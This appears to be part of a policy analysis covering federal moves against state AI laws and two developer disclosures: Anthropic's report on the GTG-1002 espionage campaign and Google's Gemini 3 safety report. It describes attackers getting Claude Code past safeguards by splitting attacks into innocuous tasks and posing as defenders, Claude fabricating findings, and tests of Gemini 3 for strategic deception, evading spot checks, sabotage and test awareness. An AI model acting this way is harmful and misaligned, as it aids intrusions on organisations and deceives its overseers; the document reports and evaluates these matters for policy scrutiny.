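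The funding threat is the tool most likely to work, because it can succeed without a legal victory. BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks, were estimated at more than $21 billion. States would argue that Congress allocated this money by formula and did not let the Commerce Department withhold it over AI policy. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt to tie transport grants to immigration enforcement. But the BEAD statute shields the department's decisions from much of the usual court review, so the outcome is uncertain.

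A small rural state might drop an AI bill rather than wait years for a ruling, while California can bear the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) offers some sign of this effect, suggesting that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, though it did not dramatically reduce the number of laws. States also had other reasons to hesitate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

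### From the draft to Order 14365

Republicans in Congress were meanwhile trying to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. This was a more direct route than the order, because Congress can preempt state laws. Trump publicly backed including a federal standard the day before the draft leaked, but several Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, opposed the plan. The attempt failed, as the one in the budget bill had in July. The White House appeared to have paused the order while Congress considered the moratorium. Trump then signed it as Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025.

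All six instruments survived. The main differences, apart from a milder title, are these:

- The draft had attacked California's new disclosure law, SB 53, and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as "purely speculative". Both criticisms are gone, and Colorado's is the only state law that the order singles out.
- The order limits the task force to laws inconsistent with the administration's AI policy, where the draft had said simply "State AI laws".
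- The bill that officials draft for Congress may not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, or a state's own use of AI.
- Agencies must consult David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, when they review their grants.

The child-safety exception, which got a lot of attention, applies only to the proposed bill. The order itself, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

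The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026, one day before the deadline. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March, and the FCC does not have to act until 90 days after it appears. On 20 March the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

### The case against Colorado's law

The first court fight began on 9 April 2026, when Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which was due to apply from 30 June. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

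According to the Justice Department's (2026) description of its complaint, Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment in two ways. First, it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups defined by characteristics such as race and sex, which the department argues pushes companies to take those characteristics into account. Second, it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department did not lead with the dormant Commerce Clause or federal regulations, the two theories that the order names.

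Colorado could answer the first point by saying that its law covered only impacts that other laws already prohibited. That would not answer the objection to the exemption, which looks like the stronger part of the federal case.

The court did not decide either question. On the day of the intervention, xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law. Weiser also said he did not intend to enforce the law until he had written rules. On 27 April a magistrate judge, without ruling on whether the law was constitutional, protected companies from penalties for violations up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported this as a pause in enforcement.

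By 9 May both chambers of Colorado's legislature had passed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 law. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), which is not an official source, says the new version drops mandatory bias audits and starts in January 2027.

The Justice Department had intervened only 15 days before, and the lawsuit probably added urgency to a change that Colorado's own politicians wanted. The legislature had already postponed the law once, and Governor Jared Polis disliked it enough to support federal preemption. The joint motion also shows that a rewrite was under discussion when the department intervened.

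On 1 July the FTC released its statement, almost four months late and only as a proposal for public comment. The FTC reasons that developers market their models as helpful, so customers expect the most accurate answer available, and a developer that quietly steers the output towards some other goal probably deceives them. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the warning covers steering to comply with legislation in Colorado and other states. By then Colorado had repealed the law in question (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

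*The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court rulings that protect editorial choices in new media. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and that the FTC should withdraw the proposal.

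### The FRONTIER Act

Congress, which does have the power to preempt state laws, moved away from the White House's request in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years. They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

Unlike a bare moratorium, the bill would replace the state rules with substantial federal ones. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with a company's revenue and AI spending. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying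 the order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. The bill would have left alone state rules on how businesses use AI, including many of those the administration disliked most, so much of a law like Colorado's could have survived. The final executive order did not mention the frontier safety laws that the bill would have displaced.

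On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed changing the clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. For example, if federal law gave a developer 15 days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within three days. This would guarantee a national minimum, but companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law, which was the White House's original complaint.

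Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, and the bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, its supporters would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority, which is unlikely to be more willing to override the states.

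## Anthropic's espionage report and the release of Gemini 3

A developer may publish facts about its models voluntarily or because a law requires it. Even a company that complies fully with a disclosure law can publish claims that no outsider has tested.

Anthropic voluntarily published its espionage report on 13 November 2025, but gave outsiders almost no way to check it. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 was partly voluntary, since EU law already required Google to assess the model's systemic risks but not to publish the results in this form. Outside groups tested the model, but Google selected them and summarised their findings itself.

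### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation against roughly 30 organisations. It disclosed the operation two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

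Anthropic called the attackers GTG-1002. In a shorter web post with the same title, it said it was highly confident that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but published no evidence for this. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry replied that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

The attackers used Claude Code, an agent Anthropic sells to programmers that can both write and run software. They built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and gave the tasks to several instances of Claude. They also posed as employees of a cybersecurity firm carrying out defensive tests. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.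 Most of the other tools were ordinary open-source security programs.

People still made the most important decisions, which Anthropic put at perhaps four to six per campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to break-in, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take.

### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the technical steps of the attacks. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests it could see. It did not publish a formula, so the percentage could be a share of hours, actions or something else.

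Two examples in the full report allow a rough check of the headline estimate. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the total time in these examples is between 86% and 99%, so the headline estimate is not obviously inflated.

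But Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude. If the attackers spent weeks building their framework or checking results elsewhere, Anthropic would have seen little of that work, and the human share of the whole campaign could be considerably larger. The web post obscures this limit by giving 80 to 90% as Claude's share of "the campaign".

The attackers had a lot to check because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For instance, it listed passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

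Over ten days the company banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its detection software and began developing an early-warning system for autonomous attacks.

On 14 November Anthropic corrected its web post's description of Claude's peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error mattered because Anthropic treats the pace of the operation as proof that Claude worked autonomously. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person typing, but ordinary scanning software is also that fast, so speed alone is weak evidence of how much Claude decided for itself.

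### The objections from security researchers

The most serious complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) pointed out that without them, defenders could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. Murray contrasted this omission with the detailed indicators that the US government's cybersecurity agency had recently published for other Chinese state-sponsored espionage. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted one consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

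This complaint seems right. Anthropic shared information privately with the authorities and some companies, which may well have helped the victims, but everyone else had to take its account on trust.

Other objections were weaker. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. But Anthropic had estimated what share of the work Claude did, not what share of requests it accepted, and published no refusal rate.

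Some researchers argued that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and Kevin Beaumont added that the attackers had invented nothing new. Anthropic had conceded much of this by reporting that the attackers used common tools and that humans approved each major stage. The main disagreement was over whether it matters that attackers can use familiar techniques with far less labour.

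Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also questioned the motives behind the report, telling Senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him. Anthropic benefits from looking powerful and careful, and Meta was a competitor with its own interest in light regulation. These interests are good reasons to ask for evidence, but they do not show that the report was wrong.

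### What later attacks showed

Anthropic has since published much more about the misuse of its models, including *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Anthropic produced these ratings itself, partly using Claude, and better detection may explain some of the rise.

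GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk actors used a similar number of techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the framework, which let Claude chain the techniques together. Most of the other attackers were less ambitious. About 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after a break-in.

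By September 2026, GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, the company reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One French-speaking activist, working alone, pursued 42 targets in a campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14. A Russian espionage operation used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it.

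People still generally chose the targets and reviewed the results. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so autonomy seems to have made attacks cheaper and more numerous but not necessarily more severe.

This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several groups. The Russian case also has some outside support, because Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026. The report's timing again raised questions about motive. WDBO, a US broadcaster, noted that it appeared two days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety concerns, while the company was preparing to go public.

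The 2025 argument that agents could not manage multi-step attacks is now hard to defend. But Anthropic's own account is still the main evidence for the details of GTG-1002, including its link to the Chinese state and the estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

### Gemini 3 and Google's two thresholds

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as a new model rather than an adjusted version of an older one. The model accepts text, images, audio and video, up to a million tokens (roughly word fragments) at a time, and has an optional "Deep Think" mode for harder problems. Google reported a score of 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and 45.1% with Deep Think. Those were strong results then, but newer models have scored far higher.

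Google assessed the model's dangers under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The framework defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model that crosses the earlier "alert threshold" may reach a CCL before its next assessment. Google considers a model acceptable to release if it is below every CCL. If a model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google has to make a "safety case", a reasoned argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

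The results come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Domain | Main result | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Accurate answers, but too little new or detailed help | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 hard tasks; 0 of 13 full attacks | Reached | Not reached |
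| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than flashcards, but not than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5 on two tasks | Not reached | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 3 of 11 situational-awareness tests; 1 of 4 stealth tests | None reported | Not reached |

### The tests in each domain

Google tested the model's ability to help with CBRN weapons using multiple-choice questions, open questions and exercises in which experts tried to extract dangerous help. The experts found that the model mostly saved time compared with a web search. Outside testers agreed on chemistry and biology, where they found some benefit for trained users but little or even negative value for others. Those testing radiological and nuclear risks rated the potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

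Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger a CBRN alert, although an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the earlier model on one set of biology questions and about equally well on a virology test. Google had changed its method in September 2025 to focus on expected real-world harm instead of capability alone. That may be a better measure, but outsiders cannot judge whether Google set the new threshold correctly, because the company did not publish it.

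In one of the cyber test's two parts, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested a single skill, such as exploiting a known weakness. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 75 attempts succeeded, so the score doesn't show how reliably the model can solve them. Gemini 3 Pro also had more tools and longer runs than the earlier models, which may explain part of the gain. It found unintended shortcuts in two challenges, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both without them.

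Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 harder challenges that simulated a whole attack, which kept it below the CCL. This result is compatible with Anthropic's account of Claude from the same month, because a model that fails to complete an attack alone could still be very useful to a team like GTG-1002. That group had a custom framework and human operators who stepped in at key points, and most of its targets still seem to have escaped a breach. Google's outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro faster than people at some well-defined tasks and weaker on hard ones.

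To test manipulation, Google recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured changes in their opinions and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but its advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant. It used manipulative language more often than the older model, even without instructions to persuade. The outside testers ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found few overtly harmful answers, but their tests did not measure whether the model can change people's minds.

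Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's ability to do AI research on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of engineering problems that take a person several hours. The model roughly doubled the older models' scores on two of the tasks, but its total score was well below the alert threshold. One of the CCLs in this area is reached only if a model can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. Outside testers found that the model was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.

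The misalignment tests measured whether a model could understand its own situation and evade oversight. In one, an agent handling customer complaints could work faster by breaking rules if it avoided detection in spot checks. Gemini 3 Pro passed few of these tests, but outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth.

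That conclusion depends on the low scores being genuine. Google looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found no examples. It did find transcripts in which the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test or an artificial environment. These transcripts make the low scores less reassuring, though they do not show that the scores were too low.

### What Google left out

Google DeepMind did not name the groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro or publish their reports, so readers have only Google's summary of the deception finding and cannot see how often or in what circumstances the model deceived anyone. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which examined whether AI helps novices with biological laboratory work, but did not report them. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models.

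The outside testers examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and so did Google's staff in the full CBRN and misalignment tests. Google says the final version was not materially more capable, which is plausible, but the evidence is Google's own testing. Google also relied on safeguards to reduce the cyber risk but did not publish how often they fail.

### The April 2026 revision

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, added a lower tier of two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. It also separates a model's risk before safeguards from the risk that remains afterward, and recommends stronger protection against theft of models that reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for misuse.

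The change matters most for misalignment. Version 3.0 called its misalignment levels "illustrative" and attached no release criteria to them. Version 3.1 keeps the first level's definition almost unchanged but requires regular risk assessments for any model that reaches it, including assessments of high-risk uses inside Google. Gemini 3 Pro would probably not have reached the new level, since Google had judged that it did not reach the old one. Version 3.1 drops the second level, which covered models whose misbehaviour might escape monitoring.

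A reviewer from GovAI, a research organisation, welcomed the new tier in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but found the stealth level vague and the boundary between significant and severe CBRN harm unexplained. The reviewer also criticised Google for not specifying when outside experts must take part or who can block a release. Both versions of the framework let Google treat the added risk of releasing a model as low if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public. That reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every developer followed it, they could all end up with weak safeguards.

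### What EU and Californian law would require

Google would now have to publish much of its report in some form. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a dishonest report could bring penalties. It does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, and it would probably not cover the manipulation study.

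The EU's code of practice, which Google and Anthropic have both signed, goes further by covering manipulation and, with some exceptions, expecting independent outside evaluation. But companies send the detailed report to the AI Office and publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

Even full compliance might not make a model safe enough. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, based a template safety framework mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

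Anthropic's espionage report would probably still be voluntary. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model escaping its developer's control, so data theft alone would not normally qualify. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, so a large theft of personal data might count. In both places the developer would report the incident to an authority, not to the public, and neither law requires it to publish indicators of compromise.
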